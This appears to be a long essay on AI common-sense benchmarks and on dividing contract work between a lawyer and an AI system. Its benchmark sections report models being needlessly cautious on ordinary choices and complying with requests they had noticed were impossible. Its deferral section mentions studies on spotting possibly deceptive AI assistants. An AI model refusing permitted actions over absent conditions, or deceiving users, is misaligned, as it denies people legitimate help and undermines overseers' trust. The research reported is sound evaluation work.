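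A director who has made five strategic decisions in a career, each in different circumstances, hasn't had much feedback either. Slow feedback is therefore a reason to distrust confident strategists, whether human or AI, and to create earlier signals where possible. Jaffe and Sherburn tried something similar by making Opus 5 keep thinking while its experiments ran. It began to write down numerical predictions and the conditions under which it would stop an experiment. Its efficiency rose by 38%, which could be chance, but writing these things down costs a company almost nothing. For instance, a plan to change software suppliers could state that the company will go back to the old software if more than 2% of orders in the first month go out late.

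Unwillingness to delegate goals is a different kind of reason because it is a choice about authority, which test scores cannot refute. None of these trials asked a model to choose its own ultimate goal, and even the models that invented their own businesses were told to make a profit. Whether people should keep the choice of goals is a separate question, but keeping it takes more work than naming a target. For example, directors who ask an AI system to get the best price from a supplier also have to tell it whether it may bluff about a rival's offer.

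## Common-sense knowledge

Directors can tell an AI system whether it may bluff about a rival's offer, but they can't tell it everything that matters in a negotiation. Nobody would think to write that one lorry can't make two deliveries at once, or that a supplier who is at a funeral shouldn't get a call about prices. People leave these things out because they expect everyone to know them. The AI researcher Douglas Lenat described common sense as what encyclopedia writers assume their readers already know, according to *Episodic Reasoning for Vision-Based Human Action Recognition*.

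Common-sense knowledge covers objects, causes, people and everyday norms. Someone who knocks a cup off a desk knows that it still exists after it drops out of sight, that it may have broken, that its owner will be annoyed, and that they should offer to clean up. Common sense is one of the knowledge stores in Fulbright's model of expertise, and he wrote that no known system requiring a lot of it had performed at expert level.

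Common-sense knowledge was hard to give to machines because there is so much of it and people rarely write it down. A system also has to work out which facts matter in a given situation. A driver knows thousands of things about cars, and almost none of them affect how to get to a car wash. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) links this difficulty to the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969.

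### Writing the facts down

In 1984, Lenat began Cyc, the best-known attempt to supply common sense by hand. Its staff wrote everyday facts and rules in a formal language so that a program could combine them by logic. For example, such a program can conclude from "a person can be in only one place at a time" and "Maria is in Madrid at noon" that Maria won't be in London for a noon meeting. Anyone who doubts the conclusion can look up the facts it came from.

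Everyday rules have exceptions, which have exceptions of their own. For example, Maria could join the meeting by video, unless its purpose is to sign a paper document. Cyc's staff wrote millions of entries over several decades, but a program like Cyc still fails when nobody has foreseen the relevant exception.

### Sentence puzzles

In the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large," "it" refers to the trophy. Changing "large" to "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase. Most people make this switch without noticing that the sentence was ambiguous.

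In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed testing machines with such pairs, which he called Winograd schemas after Terry Winograd, who had used one in his 1972 thesis. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) gives many more. Suppose Alice tries frantically to stop her daughter from chatting at a party, and the guests wonder why "she" is behaving so strangely. "She" is Alice, but changing "chatting" to "barking" makes "she" the daughter.

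Pairing the sentences rules out simple tricks. A program that always picks the nearest noun gives the same answer to both versions, so it gets only one right. Levesque also excluded sentences that a program could solve by word association. A sentence about a race car passing a school bus because "it" was going so fast would be too easy, since "race car" and "fast" often appear together.

Six systems entered the only formal contest, in 2016. The best scored 58%, where guessing would give about 50%. Most of the others relied on hand-coded knowledge and did no better than chance. Three years later, language models trained on large amounts of text and then on similar puzzles reached 90%.

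Kocijan and colleagues, including two of the challenge's developers, concluded that it was not an adequate test of common sense. They had assumed that a machine would need common sense to solve the puzzles because people do. But other researchers found that scores fell significantly once they corrected for lenient marking, leftover clues in the sentences and test material in the training data. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, had warned in a 2011 email that engineers would find clever ways to solve this one narrow problem without making machines understand language. The corrected scores support his prediction, but they cover only systems trained for the task, not later models that solve such puzzles without special training.

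### Large multiple-choice tests

Good Winograd schemas are slow to write. Ernest Davis, who wrote most of them, managed about three an hour. Researchers therefore turned to much larger collections of multiple-choice questions. *Extending Automated Deduction for Commonsense Reasoning* (2020) gives the example "My body cast a shadow over the grass," where the choice is between two causes, that the sun was rising or that someone had cut the grass. People scored 100% on such questions and an early language model scored about 74%. Later models closed most of that gap.

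Other collections test different kinds of common sense. In HellaSwag, the task is to choose the sentence that most plausibly continues a description of an everyday event. Social IQA contains questions about people's motives and reactions, and Physical IQA contains questions about how to use objects.

A high score on these tests would be useful to a firm if it predicted how well a system handles other tasks that need common sense. Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, checked this by comparing 23 open-weight models' scores on four common-sense tests with their results on eight other tasks, accounting for the models' size and general ability.

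The scores consistently improved predictions for only two of the eight tasks, which were working out what a character wrongly believes and following physical events through a short story. They were of little use for predicting how well a model would recognise sarcasm. Matching the type of test to the type of task, social or physical, didn't noticeably improve predictions, and neither did using cleaned-up versions of the tests. Several of the tasks had fewer than 100 questions, so the analysis may have missed some real links. Even so, a high Social IQA score isn't a good reason for a firm to pick a system to deal with upset customers.

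### The car wash

Learning from text got around the problem that people rarely state common-sense facts. Hardly anyone writes that a car has to be at the car wash to be washed, but many stories about people driving there imply it. A model trained to predict the next word in such stories can learn the fact without anyone entering it. It also learns the more common pattern that people walk to places nearby.

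In February 2026, a user of the social network Mastodon posted a question in which these two patterns conflict. He wanted to wash his car at a car wash 50 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive. All four AI assistants he tried recommended walking. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a follow-up test of 53 models in which only five answered correctly every time. *BrainBench* (2026) contains other brainteasers with a hidden physical condition, and models answered only 40% of them correctly on average.

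Li and colleagues point out that the right answer isn't good evidence of common sense either. A model may answer "drive" because it recognises that the car must be at the car wash, or because it tends to favour driving. One can distinguish these by asking about going to the car wash to buy a gift card. A model that still answers "drive" probably wasn't reasoning about where the car needs to be.

They wrote 100 pairs of this kind, each with two possible actions to choose from. In one version an unstated fact rules out the obvious action, and in the other a small edit removes that fact. One pair, for instance, changes a couch to a lamp, which is light enough to carry. Their measure is

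selectivity = *p*<sub>A</sub> − *p*<sub>R</sub>

where *p*<sub>A</sub> is how often the model chooses the more cautious action when the fact applies, and *p*<sub>R</sub> is how often it does so when the fact is absent. A perfect score is 1, and a model that always chooses the cautious action gets 0.

| | Cautious when the fact applies | Cautious when it doesn't | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 |
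| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 |
| People | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 |

The best model did about as well as people, and the other nine did worse. All ten models were more likely to act on a condition that wasn't there than to miss one that was. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed one, but it was needlessly cautious nearly a fifth of the time. The human score is somewhat inflated because the researchers used the same people's answers to decide which pairs to keep.

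Another of their experiments shows how a model can have the relevant knowledge and still answer wrongly. They asked seven open models the car wash question at distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. Six of the seven favoured walking at short distances and switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. A model that treated the car's presence as a requirement would have favoured driving at every distance. The need for the car made the models more likely to favour driving, but a short distance could outweigh it.

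### Distracting details

Models do much worse when a request is full of irrelevant numbers. For *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 requests for calculations or plans that rest on something impossible, such as igniting a lighter 50 metres under water or paying with a photograph of banknotes. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of twelve models, identifying the problem and declining in 54.8% of cases. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which had the highest selectivity on the paired questions, did so in only 14.4%.

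These figures don't show how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use, because Wu and colleagues kept the requests that a strong model had answered wrongly. The contrast for DeepSeek V4 Pro is still informative. A choice between two short options makes it fairly obvious that there is a decision to make, whereas a request for a detailed calculation encourages the model to start calculating.

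Sometimes a model notices that part of a request is impossible and complies anyway. GLM-5.1 did this in 44% of all cases. When Wu and colleagues asked four models directly about the impossible part, the models gave a sound refusal in over 90% of the cases where they had previously noticed it but complied. The researchers conclude that the failures come from not applying knowledge rather than from lacking it. That is convincing for these cases, but they didn't ask again about the cases where a model had shown no sign of noticing the impossible part.

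Telling models to check first whether the task is possible also helped considerably. But every request in this test was impossible, so a model that had only become more likely to call any task impossible would also score better. Li and colleagues tried three prompts on each of four models, and only one of the twelve combinations improved selectivity. One prompt raised GPT-5.4's score by 9 points on questions where the hidden condition always applied, but did not improve its selectivity on the pairs.

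The surrounding instructions also matter. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the car wash question correctly in all 100 attempts with a short prompt that guided its reasoning. With the same prompt inside a commercial product's much longer instructions, the model was right in 0 of 20 attempts under one set-up and 6 of 20 under another. This is only one question, but a firm's own instructions are often long, so it makes sense to test a system with them in place.

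Developers have released stronger models since these studies, so the exact scores will soon be out of date, but the difference between having a fact and using it will probably matter for longer.

### Objects that are really there

All of these tests are in words, including the ones about physical objects. They don't measure whether a system that has learned from text that wet glasses are slippery can hold one without dropping it.

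AI systems are weak at reasoning about objects even when tested in words. Object permanence had the lowest estimated level in the capability profiles by Prunty and colleagues, and the six systems correctly answered only 45.8% of the questions that needed it, compared with 56% to 65% for every other dimension. The low accuracy is easier to trust than the estimated level, because object permanence was the hardest dimension to separate from the others. Some of the failures that lowered the estimate may have been failures of planning or causal reasoning.

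Robots show how much harder it is to act on physical common sense. Their success rate at household tasks is 12%, according to Stanford's 2026 AI Index. Margondai and colleagues, who cite this figure, set the human rate at 100% because people do such tasks routinely, not because anyone measured it. A robot can also fail for reasons unrelated to common sense, such as a weak grip or a badly placed camera. The 12% rate is therefore a good reason not to leave a robot to clear up a warehouse alone, but it doesn't measure how much physical common sense the robot has.

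Video could supply some of what text leaves out. A model that learns to predict the next moments of a clip has to pick up regularities in how things fall, roll and disappear behind each other, even if nobody describes them. But a clip doesn't show how heavy a box is or how hard to hold a glass, and a generated video can look realistic while the objects in it behave impossibly. A robot can learn about weight and grip from its own attempts, but these are slower to collect than video and sometimes break objects.

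### How common is common sense?

Most of these tests assume that people agree on the answers. Whiting and Watts (2024), in *A framework for quantifying individual and collective common sense*, tested that assumption with 4,407 statements and 2,046 people. Each person saw 50 statements and said whether they agreed with each one and whether they thought most other people would.

People agreed most on plain factual statements about the physical world, according to *Commonsensicality*, an account from CSSLab, the laboratory Watts founded. Demographic differences such as race and political leaning mattered surprisingly little. When Whiting and Watts looked for groups of people who all accepted the same statements, most of the groups were small or shared few statements. That result is less certain, because each person rated only about 1% of the statements and a statistical model filled in the rest.

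Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, put the same questions to 35 language models. They scored each model on how often it agreed with the human majority (consensus) and how often it correctly predicted what the majority thought (awareness), then combined the two:

commonsensicality = √(consensus × awareness)

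The best model, Mixtral-8x22B, scored higher than 64.5% of the people, but 25 of the 35 models were below the human median. Many of the models were already old. A low score also doesn't necessarily mean poor judgement. For example, 12 of the 21 people who rated "Eighty percent of success is showing up" agreed with it and nine disagreed, but a model that disagrees loses credit.

The right standard of comparison for an AI system therefore depends on the question. A poll of the public would add nothing to a question that has a right answer, such as whether a car must be at the car wash to be washed. But whether a supplier would find a Sunday call rude depends on the supplier, so the people who deal with that supplier are a better standard than a benchmark's author or the average answer of 2,046 strangers.

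### What is left for a person to notice

A person working with an AI system often contributes by noticing an unusual fact that makes the standard answer wrong. Psychologists call this a "broken leg" case, after an example from Paul Meehl. Suppose an AI system reviewing a software contract recommends the usual 30 days for moving the company's data to a new supplier. The contract ends on 30 November, and a person might notice that the move would fall in December, when the company's warehouses are busiest.

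If the end date and the monthly orders are in the files, the system has the information it needs, and the results on paired questions suggest that a good recent model will often connect the two. It is less likely to do so if it is calculating transfer costs at the time, or if the firm's instructions are many pages long. But if the problem is that the only employee who understands the old software is about to resign and has told only the lawyer, better common sense won't help, because the system doesn't have that information.

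As models improve, a lawyer's contribution is likely to depend more on knowing facts the system doesn't have access to, and less on being the only one who can tell that those facts matter. The lawyer also has to watch for needless warnings, such as one about the December rush on a contract that ends in May.

A firm can test its own system as Li and colleagues did. It can take a past case in which an unusual fact changed the decision, write a second version without that fact, and run both versions several times with the system's normal instructions. If the system gives the standard answer for both versions, it is missing the fact, and a person needs to check for such facts before anyone acts on its advice. If it recommends the exception for both, it would have appeared to pass a test that used only the original case.

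## Choosing who does what

Suppose a company finds in tests that its AI system judges contract clauses about as well as its lawyer and drafts them much faster. The company still has to decide whether the lawyer or the system does each step. Engineers, economists and computer scientists have proposed several rules for this decision, which can lead to opposite choices for the same step.

### Give each skill to whoever does it better

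In 1951, the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on how to design an air traffic control system. It contained eleven statements about what people and "present-day machines" each did better. Engineers now call these statements the Fitts list.

| People did better at | Machines did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
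| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal of information for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Reasoning deductively, including calculating |
| Reasoning inductively (from particular cases to general conclusions) | Doing many things at once |
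| Exercising judgement | |

The Fitts list suggests automating whatever machines do better and leaving the rest to people. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, defend the list as easy to understand and largely accurate about what designers automate. In aviation, for example, computers mostly collect data and handle routine control, while people diagnose problems, plan and decide. The list also gives a definite answer, whereas many later methods only name factors to consider.

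But de Winter and Dodou treat the list as a theory that explains designers' past choices, not as a guide to future ones. Designers may usually automate routine work, but that doesn't mean they are right to do so every time.

Several of the entries are also out of date. The 1951 report said that nobody had built a machine that could reason inductively, which machine learning now does. Recalling facts has moved to the machines' side too, since it was the strongest ability in the capability profiles by Prunty and colleagues. Fitts wrote in 1962 that he had fallen into a trap by making a list, and called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading". He had noticed that once psychologists can describe mathematically how people do something, engineers can presumably build a machine to do it, which would mean the left-hand column lists what psychologists couldn't yet explain.

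A company can fix this by replacing the 1951 entries with its own current measurements. Prunty and colleagues suggest asking experts what their work requires rather than what they think AI can do, because the requirements change more slowly than AI's abilities. The company can then keep its description of the work and update only the measurements when a new system comes out.

Even with perfect measurements, the rule can lead to bad choices. It doesn't settle who should do a task when the lawyer and the system are equally good, or when neither is good enough. It also doesn't account for time. If the system is better at everything, the rule assigns it every task, even if it can't finish by the deadline and the lawyer has nothing to do.

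### Follow comparative advantage

Economists have a standard answer to that last problem, which they now call comparative advantage. In 1817, David Ricardo used the idea to explain why a country might import goods that it could make more cheaply itself. Importing them frees its workers to make something in which they have an even bigger lead.

Suppose that in an hour the lawyer can evaluate 4 clauses or draft 2, while the AI system can evaluate 40 or draft 400. Assume for now that their work is equally good. The system is faster at both, but every evaluation takes time that could go into drafting:

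cost of one evaluation = drafts per hour / evaluations per hour

For each evaluation, the lawyer gives up 2/4, or half a draft, while the system gives up 400/40, or ten drafts. The lawyer gives up much less, so the lawyer should evaluate.

To see the gain, suppose the company needs 20 evaluations in the next hour and as many drafts as possible.

| Arrangement | Evaluations | Drafts |
|---|---|---|
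| The system works alone | 20 | 200 |
| The lawyer drafts and the system does the rest | 20 | 202 |
| The lawyer evaluates and the system does the rest | 20 | 240 |

When the lawyer does 4 of the evaluations, the system has 6 more minutes for drafting, enough for 40 drafts. When the lawyer drafts instead, the company gains only 2 drafts.

This advantage disappears if the system has time to spare. Say the company needs only 100 drafts and the 20 evaluations. The system can do all of it in 45 minutes, so the lawyer's help frees system time that nobody will use. The same is true if the company can cheaply run a second copy. Comparative advantage is therefore a reason to give the lawyer work only while the system's time is scarce, for example because of a usage limit or a high price.

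AI time can be expensive, as it was in the ARC-AGI-3 games, but in most offices the lawyer's time is scarcer. The company should then give the lawyer the steps where an hour of their time improves the result most.

Comparative advantage also doesn't determine how much the lawyer will be paid. The 4 evaluations the lawyer does in an hour save 6 minutes of the system's time, so an hour of the lawyer's work is worth a tenth of an hour of the system's. If the lawyer costs $50 an hour, hiring the lawyer to evaluate makes sense only if the system costs more than $500 an hour. If the system costs $20 an hour, the lawyer's hour is worth $2 to the company, which is too little to live on, even though evaluating is still the lawyer's comparative advantage.

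The assignment can also reverse when only the system changes. Suppose a new version can evaluate 1,000 clauses an hour and still draft 400. In the time it takes to evaluate one clause, the system could draft 0.4 of a clause, while the lawyer could draft half of one. The system now gives up less drafting per evaluation, so the lawyer should draft.

All of this depends on the lawyer and the system doing equally good work. If the lawyer catches mistakes that the system misses, counting evaluations per hour undervalues the lawyer. If the lawyer needs ten minutes to read each of the system's drafts before evaluating it, four evaluations an hour is too high an estimate.

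### Set a level of automation for each stage

So far, each step has gone entirely to the lawyer or the system, but the two can also share a step. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of remote-controlled undersea vehicles, sets out ten levels of automation. At level 1 the person does everything, and at level 10 the computer acts alone and ignores the person. The levels in between are more useful. At level 4 the computer suggests one option, at level 5 it carries out that option if the person approves, at level 6 the person has a limited time to stop it before it acts, and at level 7 it acts and then reports what it did.

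Parasuraman and colleagues proposed setting a separate level of automation for each of their four stages, from acquiring information to acting. A company can then give the system freedom where mistakes do little harm and restrict it where they could do a lot. The AI system could read contracts and compare them with the standard wording on its own, suggest one response to each departure, and send that response only after the lawyer approves. A mistake in the comparison would waste a few minutes of the lawyer's time, but a mistaken email to the supplier might commit the company to something.

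*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) suggests that the effects of automation depend on which stage of a task is automated. In the experiment, 30 people ran a simulation at various levels of automation, and the automation failed several times. People benefited most when the computer carried out the actions, but only while it was working normally. After a failure, people recovered less well if they had not been carrying out the actions themselves. Letting the computer choose between options reduced people's workload but improved results only slightly.

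Most surprisingly, performance was significantly worse when people and the computer generated options together than when either did so alone. Having a company's lawyer and AI system brainstorm negotiating positions together may therefore not work better than leaving the task to one of them. But the experiment was small and used much simpler software than today's language models, so the result is a reason to test the arrangement rather than rule it out.

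A company can use the scale to describe its options, but not to choose between them. *Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function* (2024) cites a review by Roth and colleagues, who concluded that dividing work is fundamentally about exploring trade-offs between alternatives. For instance, requiring approval for every email gives the lawyer more control but takes more of their time. Predicting the results of each choice is also hard. Jamieson and Skraaning, who doubt the predictions of models built on stages and levels, agree that results probably depend on things such as teamwork and trust as well as on how people process information.

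### Decide case by case

A level of automation usually applies to every case of a given kind, even though a reporting clause, for example, may be routine or bizarre. Deferral instead uses a rule to send each case to either the AI system or the person. In the simplest version, the system answers when its confidence is above a threshold, and the person answers otherwise.

The choice should depend on how likely each of them is to be right. If *L* is the cost of a wrong answer and *c* is the extra cost of the person's time, it pays to send a case to the person when

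(*p*<sub>person</sub> − *p*<sub>AI</sub>) × *L* > *c*

Suppose a mistake costs $1,000 and the lawyer's time costs $50 a clause. If the lawyer would be right 90% of the time on clauses like this one and the system 70%, sending it to the lawyer avoids $200 of expected losses. If the system would be right 88% of the time, sending it to the lawyer avoids only $20 of expected losses, which is less than the $50 fee. The system's confidence isn't enough to decide whether to send a clause to the lawyer, because it is at best an estimate of *p*<sub>AI</sub>, and a clause the system is unsure about may be just as hard for the lawyer.

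Deferral works best when people and AI systems make different mistakes. In *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025) explain that such differences may arise because one has information the other lacks, or because the two process the same information differently. In one of their experiments, an AI model estimated house prices from a table of data, and people who saw its estimates could also see a photograph of each house. The people made the final estimates, so this wasn't deferral, but the combination did better than either alone.

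Deferral has produced a small gain in at least one study. Jain and colleagues (2025) found that people answered 80.6% of a set of fact-checking questions correctly, an AI system 87.7%, and a combination of the two 89.3%.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried to get a similar gain on a much wider range of work. Their questions covered scientific knowledge, searching for facts, understanding long texts, and judging whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. More than 420 people answered them online, at least three per question. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered each question 20 times and stated its confidence each time. For each question, the researchers took the people's most common answer and the model's most common answer.

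They first adjusted the confidence scores to match how often the answers were right. They then used 40% of the questions to find the best thresholds and tested the resulting rules on the other 952 questions. The people were right on 49.9% of these, the AI system on 68.9%, and the best combination on 69.3%.

That gain of 0.4 percentage points is about four questions, too few for the study to distinguish from chance. The gain was small partly because the AI system was wrong and the people right on only 8.9% of the questions. But if a perfect rule had sent those questions to people, accuracy would have been about 78%. The real rules captured very little of the available gain, mainly because they couldn't identify the right questions to send. The model's confidence was often as high for wrong answers as for right ones. On the questions about suspicious behaviour, its confidence was no better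 than chance at distinguishing them.

The same problem appeared on 122 of the questions where the AI system was least confident. The system answered 37.7% correctly and people answered 35.2%, so sending all of them to people would have slightly lowered accuracy. Perfect routing would have reached 53.3%, but the threshold rules reached at most 41.8%.

These results don't show that deferral will fail in a law firm. The people in the study weren't experts in the subjects, and a lawyer has a much better chance of catching a system's legal mistakes. A stronger model would make different mistakes from GPT-5-mini, and its confidence might be a better guide to its accuracy. But a company shouldn't assume that sending uncertain cases to a person will work until it has checked whether the system is less confident when it is wrong.

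Routing by case type may work better than routing by confidence. In the disagreements Xu and colleagues examined, people were better at noticing social manipulation, while the AI system was better at noticing technical threats. On one set of search questions, people did well when a single search was enough, and the system was good at combining several facts. A company could look for similar patterns in its own records. It might then send the lawyer every clause that depends on what somebody promised in a meeting, however confident the system is.

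The study also tested another way of sharing questions, in which GPT-5-mini split each one into an average of about nine smaller questions and passed the ones it was unsure about to people. On 16 questions about long texts, this method was 62.5% accurate, compared with 37.5% for people working unaided. On 17 transcripts of possibly deceptive AI assistants, it produced no correct answers, because the smaller questions were about the topic of the conversation, such as gardening, and none of them covered whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. When a company divides a job into steps, somebody should check that one of the steps answers the original question.

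### Let machines predict and people judge

Evaluating a plan involves forecasting its outcomes and valuing them. In *Prediction Machines* (2018), the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb would give the forecasting to machines and leave the valuing, which they call judgement, to people. They describe AI as a technology that makes prediction cheap. As predictions get cheaper, companies can use them in more decisions, which makes good judgement more valuable.

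Suppose the supplier offers to raise its cap on liability for $20,000. Without the higher cap, a week-long software failure would cost the company $500,000 that it couldn't recover. The higher cap is worth buying if the probability of such a failure is above

$20,000 / $500,000 = 4%

If the AI system estimates the probability at 3%, the company should not buy the cap. But suppose the failure would also delay deliveries to hospitals, and the directors consider that as bad as losing another $500,000. The threshold then falls to 2%, and the company should buy the cap. The prediction is still 3%, so the decision changed only because of the directors' judgement.

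This division suits decisions that a company makes often and can measure. It also goes out of date less easily than the Fitts list as AI improves, because a more accurate forecast doesn't determine how much the directors should care about hospitals.

But prediction and judgement are hard to separate in practice. The $500,000 is largely a prediction, since somebody had to estimate how many orders the company would lose. Choosing what to predict requires judgement, and if a system forecasts software failures but not data leaks, that choice affects what the directors discuss. An AI system can also learn to predict people's judgements. Given a thousand past decisions about liability caps, it may be able to predict quite accurately what the directors would choose in the next case.

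The directors might reasonably let the system make such routine choices. But a prediction of what they would choose can repeat their past mistakes, and it is least reliable when the trade-off is new. If they want to make every judgement themselves, they need a reason other than the system's lack of ability, such as their responsibility to the company's owners.

### The objection to dividing work by lists

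Dekker and Woods (2002) think the search for the right rule is misguided. In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, they argue that lists of who does what cannot improve coordination between people and machines. "MABA-MABA" is short for "men are better at, machines are better at", a nickname for the Fitts list. A machine never simply replaces a person at one step, because automation transforms people's work and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. Dekker and Woods think it is more important to ask how to make people and machines "get along together".

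*The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) describes a 1996 study of operating theatres with new equipment for monitoring patients during heart surgery. The standard display didn't let staff follow rapid changes in blood pressure, so they worked out their own set-up. Before each operation, technicians plugged in the cables, labelled each channel, zeroed the sensors, chose which channels to show and called up the right window. Staff came to call the result the "normal" screen, though they had to recreate it every time. A list that gave "measure blood pressure" to the machine would have left out all this work.

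Hollnagel and Dekker add that the work people imagine when they design a system always differs from the work people actually do. Workers make up the difference by improvising. Comparisons of people with machines tend to treat this variability as a weakness, because machines are more consistent, but many systems wouldn't work without it. A company that divides up a lawyer's job from a written description may therefore hand steps to an AI system without noticing what the lawyer was doing to make them work together.

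De Winter and Dodou reply that theories about cooperation are hard to test and give no guidance on whether to automate a particular function. They cite Lintern, who argues that anyone who wants to work with engineers must keep a concrete interest in who does what. They add that the 1951 report had already warned against assuming that people could monitor a complex machine and take over when it broke down. Parasuraman and colleagues also recognised that automation changes human work when they proposed their stages, so using a list doesn't require believing in simple substitution.

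In *The "Problem" of Automation*, Norman (1989) blames bad design, especially too little feedback to people, rather than automation itself. If he is right, some of the new work is avoidable. In the operating theatres, for example, equipment that remembered the staff's preferred screen might have saved much of the preparation.

Dekker and Woods are convincing about what lists leave out, but less convincing about abandoning the question of who does what. Getting a lawyer and an AI system to work well together doesn't determine which of them should email the supplier. It is more practical to divide the work, observe what new tasks appear, and count them before deciding whether the division was worthwhile.

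### Choosing for one task

Suppose the company receives 200 supplier contracts a year and must decide whether the security-reporting clause in each one is acceptable. It gives the lawyer and the AI system the same 200 old clauses, for which senior lawyers have agreed on the right answers. These are the invented results:

| Type of clause | Number | Lawyer right | AI system right |
|---|---|---|---|
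| Complete in itself | 160 | 142 | 156 |
| Refers to another document | 40 | 34 | 28 |
| Total | 200 | 176 | 184 |

The company could then choose as follows:

1. State what the step must produce and what a mistake costs. The result is "acceptable" or "not acceptable", and the directors, who have to judge how much a missed security warning matters, put the cost of a wrong answer at $1,000.
2. Start with whoever does better overall. That is the AI system, with 92% against the lawyer's 88%.
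3. Check whose time is scarce. The system can read all 200 clauses in minutes, while the lawyer would need 50 hours at 15 minutes each. There is no need to give the lawyer clauses just to free up the system.
4. Look for a recognisable type of case where the other one does better. On clauses that refer to another document, the lawyer is right 85% of the time and the system 70%. At $100 an hour, the lawyer's time costs $25 a clause and avoids $150 of expected losses, so these 40 clauses should go to the lawyer. The pair would then get 190 of the 200 right, or 95%.
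5. Decide what the system may do without approval. It can file acceptable clauses itself, but the lawyer approves any rejection before it goes to the supplier, because a mistaken one could delay a delivery.
6. List the new work and who will do it. Somebody has to make sure that clauses referring to other documents reach the lawyer, approve the rejections, check a sample of the clauses the system accepted, and update its instructions when the law changes. If this takes the lawyer 12 hours a year, the lawyer's total is 22 hours, not the 10 needed to read the 40 clauses.
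7. Ask whether anything besides performance should change the answer. The law might require a lawyer to decide, for instance, or the company might share the view of Trifonov and Levit (2026), in *The generative paradox*, that what people can still do without AI should be one of the goals when dividing work.

The division saves 28 hours of the lawyer's time a year and should reduce mistakes, but the 95% is probably too optimistic. Forty clauses is a small sample, so the lawyer's lead of six on that type could be due to chance. The company also chose the division after seeing these results, so it needs to test the division on new contracts.

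## Testing whether the pair does better than either alone

The company's 95% is only a prediction, made by adding the lawyer's results on one type of clause to the AI system's results on the other before anyone had watched the two work together. The plan also has the lawyer approve every rejection before it goes to the supplier. The lawyer will cancel some of the system's rejections rightly and others wrongly, and the company can't tell which will happen more often without testing the whole arrangement.

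### Three arms

The test needs to compare the lawyer alone, the system alone, and the two working together as the company plans. If the company doesn't test the system alone, it could end up paying a lawyer who makes the system's answers worse, as people did with the fake hotel reviews. If it doesn't test the lawyer alone, it can't tell whether the system helps the lawyer, which is what matters if the law requires a lawyer to decide. If it doesn't test the two together, it can only guess what the lawyer will do with the system's advice.

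The arms also have to be comparable. The system working alone should get the same files and instructions as it does in the pair. The lawyer working alone should get as much time as in the pair, because a second look at a clause may improve the answer even without AI.

A lawyer who sees the same clause in two arms of the test may remember it. One solution is to use two groups of lawyers. Another is to have each lawyer write down an answer, look at the system's answer, and then make a final decision. This second design needs fewer cases and shows which answers changed, but committing to an answer first may alter how people use the advice.

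Small tests are rarely conclusive. Suppose the pair really is right 95% of the time and the system 92%, and they give different answers on 7% of clauses. The company would need about 600 clauses to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which would take three years to collect at 200 contracts a year. A shorter test can still reveal a large loss.

### Experiments with an arm missing

Fulbright's own experiments show how much the results depend on which conditions are compared. He proposed measuring a pair's performance by its cognitive accuracy, the tendency to produce the desired result, and its cognitive precision, the tendency to produce nothing else. If a lawyer and an AI system list the risky clauses in a contract, their list is accurate if it contains the real risks and precise if it leaves out harmless clauses.

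In *Calculating Cognitive Augmentation* (Fulbright, 2022), 46 students had ten minutes to think of ways to stop broken clay targets from harming the grass at a shooting range. Some received no hints, and others received five or ten general ones, such as "use a disposable object". Fulbright wanted solutions that changed the targets, for example by making them biodegradable, because most people first think of covering or cleaning the field. The share of such solutions was 27% without hints, 40% with five and 47% with ten.

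Fulbright reports the largest change as a 74% increase in accuracy, because the share of desired solutions rose from 27% to 47%, and a 27% increase in precision, because the share of other solutions fell from 73% to 53%. These are the same result counted twice, since any rise in the first share lowers the second by the same amount. Fulbright also picked the hints to steer students towards the solutions he had chosen as desirable. The experiment therefore shows that the hints worked as intended, but not that the students' ideas got better.

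The second experiment in *On the Augmentation of Cognitive Accuracy and Cognitive Precision in Human/Cog Ensembles* (Fulbright, 2023) used four puzzles with right answers, so accuracy and precision could differ. Accuracy was the success rate, and precision depended on the number of attempts.

| Help received | Failed | Average attempts per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 75% | 18–22 |
| A rule for the puzzle | about 37% | 11–16 |
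| An example of a solved puzzle | about 25% | 7–8 |

These are large gains, but no AI system took part in either experiment. Fulbright supplied the hints himself to separate the effect of the information from that of the software. The results show how much good advice can help. A real system sometimes gives bad advice, and one that could write a correct example of a solved puzzle might also be able to solve the puzzle alone.

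The gain on the shooting-range problem disappeared when students used a real system. *Does Using ChatGPT Result in Human Cognitive Augmentation?* (Fulbright and Morrison, 2024) compared 13 students who worked on the problem with ChatGPT 3.5 to 13 who worked without it. Ideas about the field outnumbered ideas about the targets by nearly the same ratio in both groups, 3.75 to 1 and 3.8 to 1. Some ChatGPT users also proposed teaching shooters about gun safety, which would not help the grass. Fulbright and Morrison call this "negative cognitive augmentation". The model is now very old and the groups were small, so the result is a poor guide to current systems, but it does show why simulated advice can't replace testing people with a real system.

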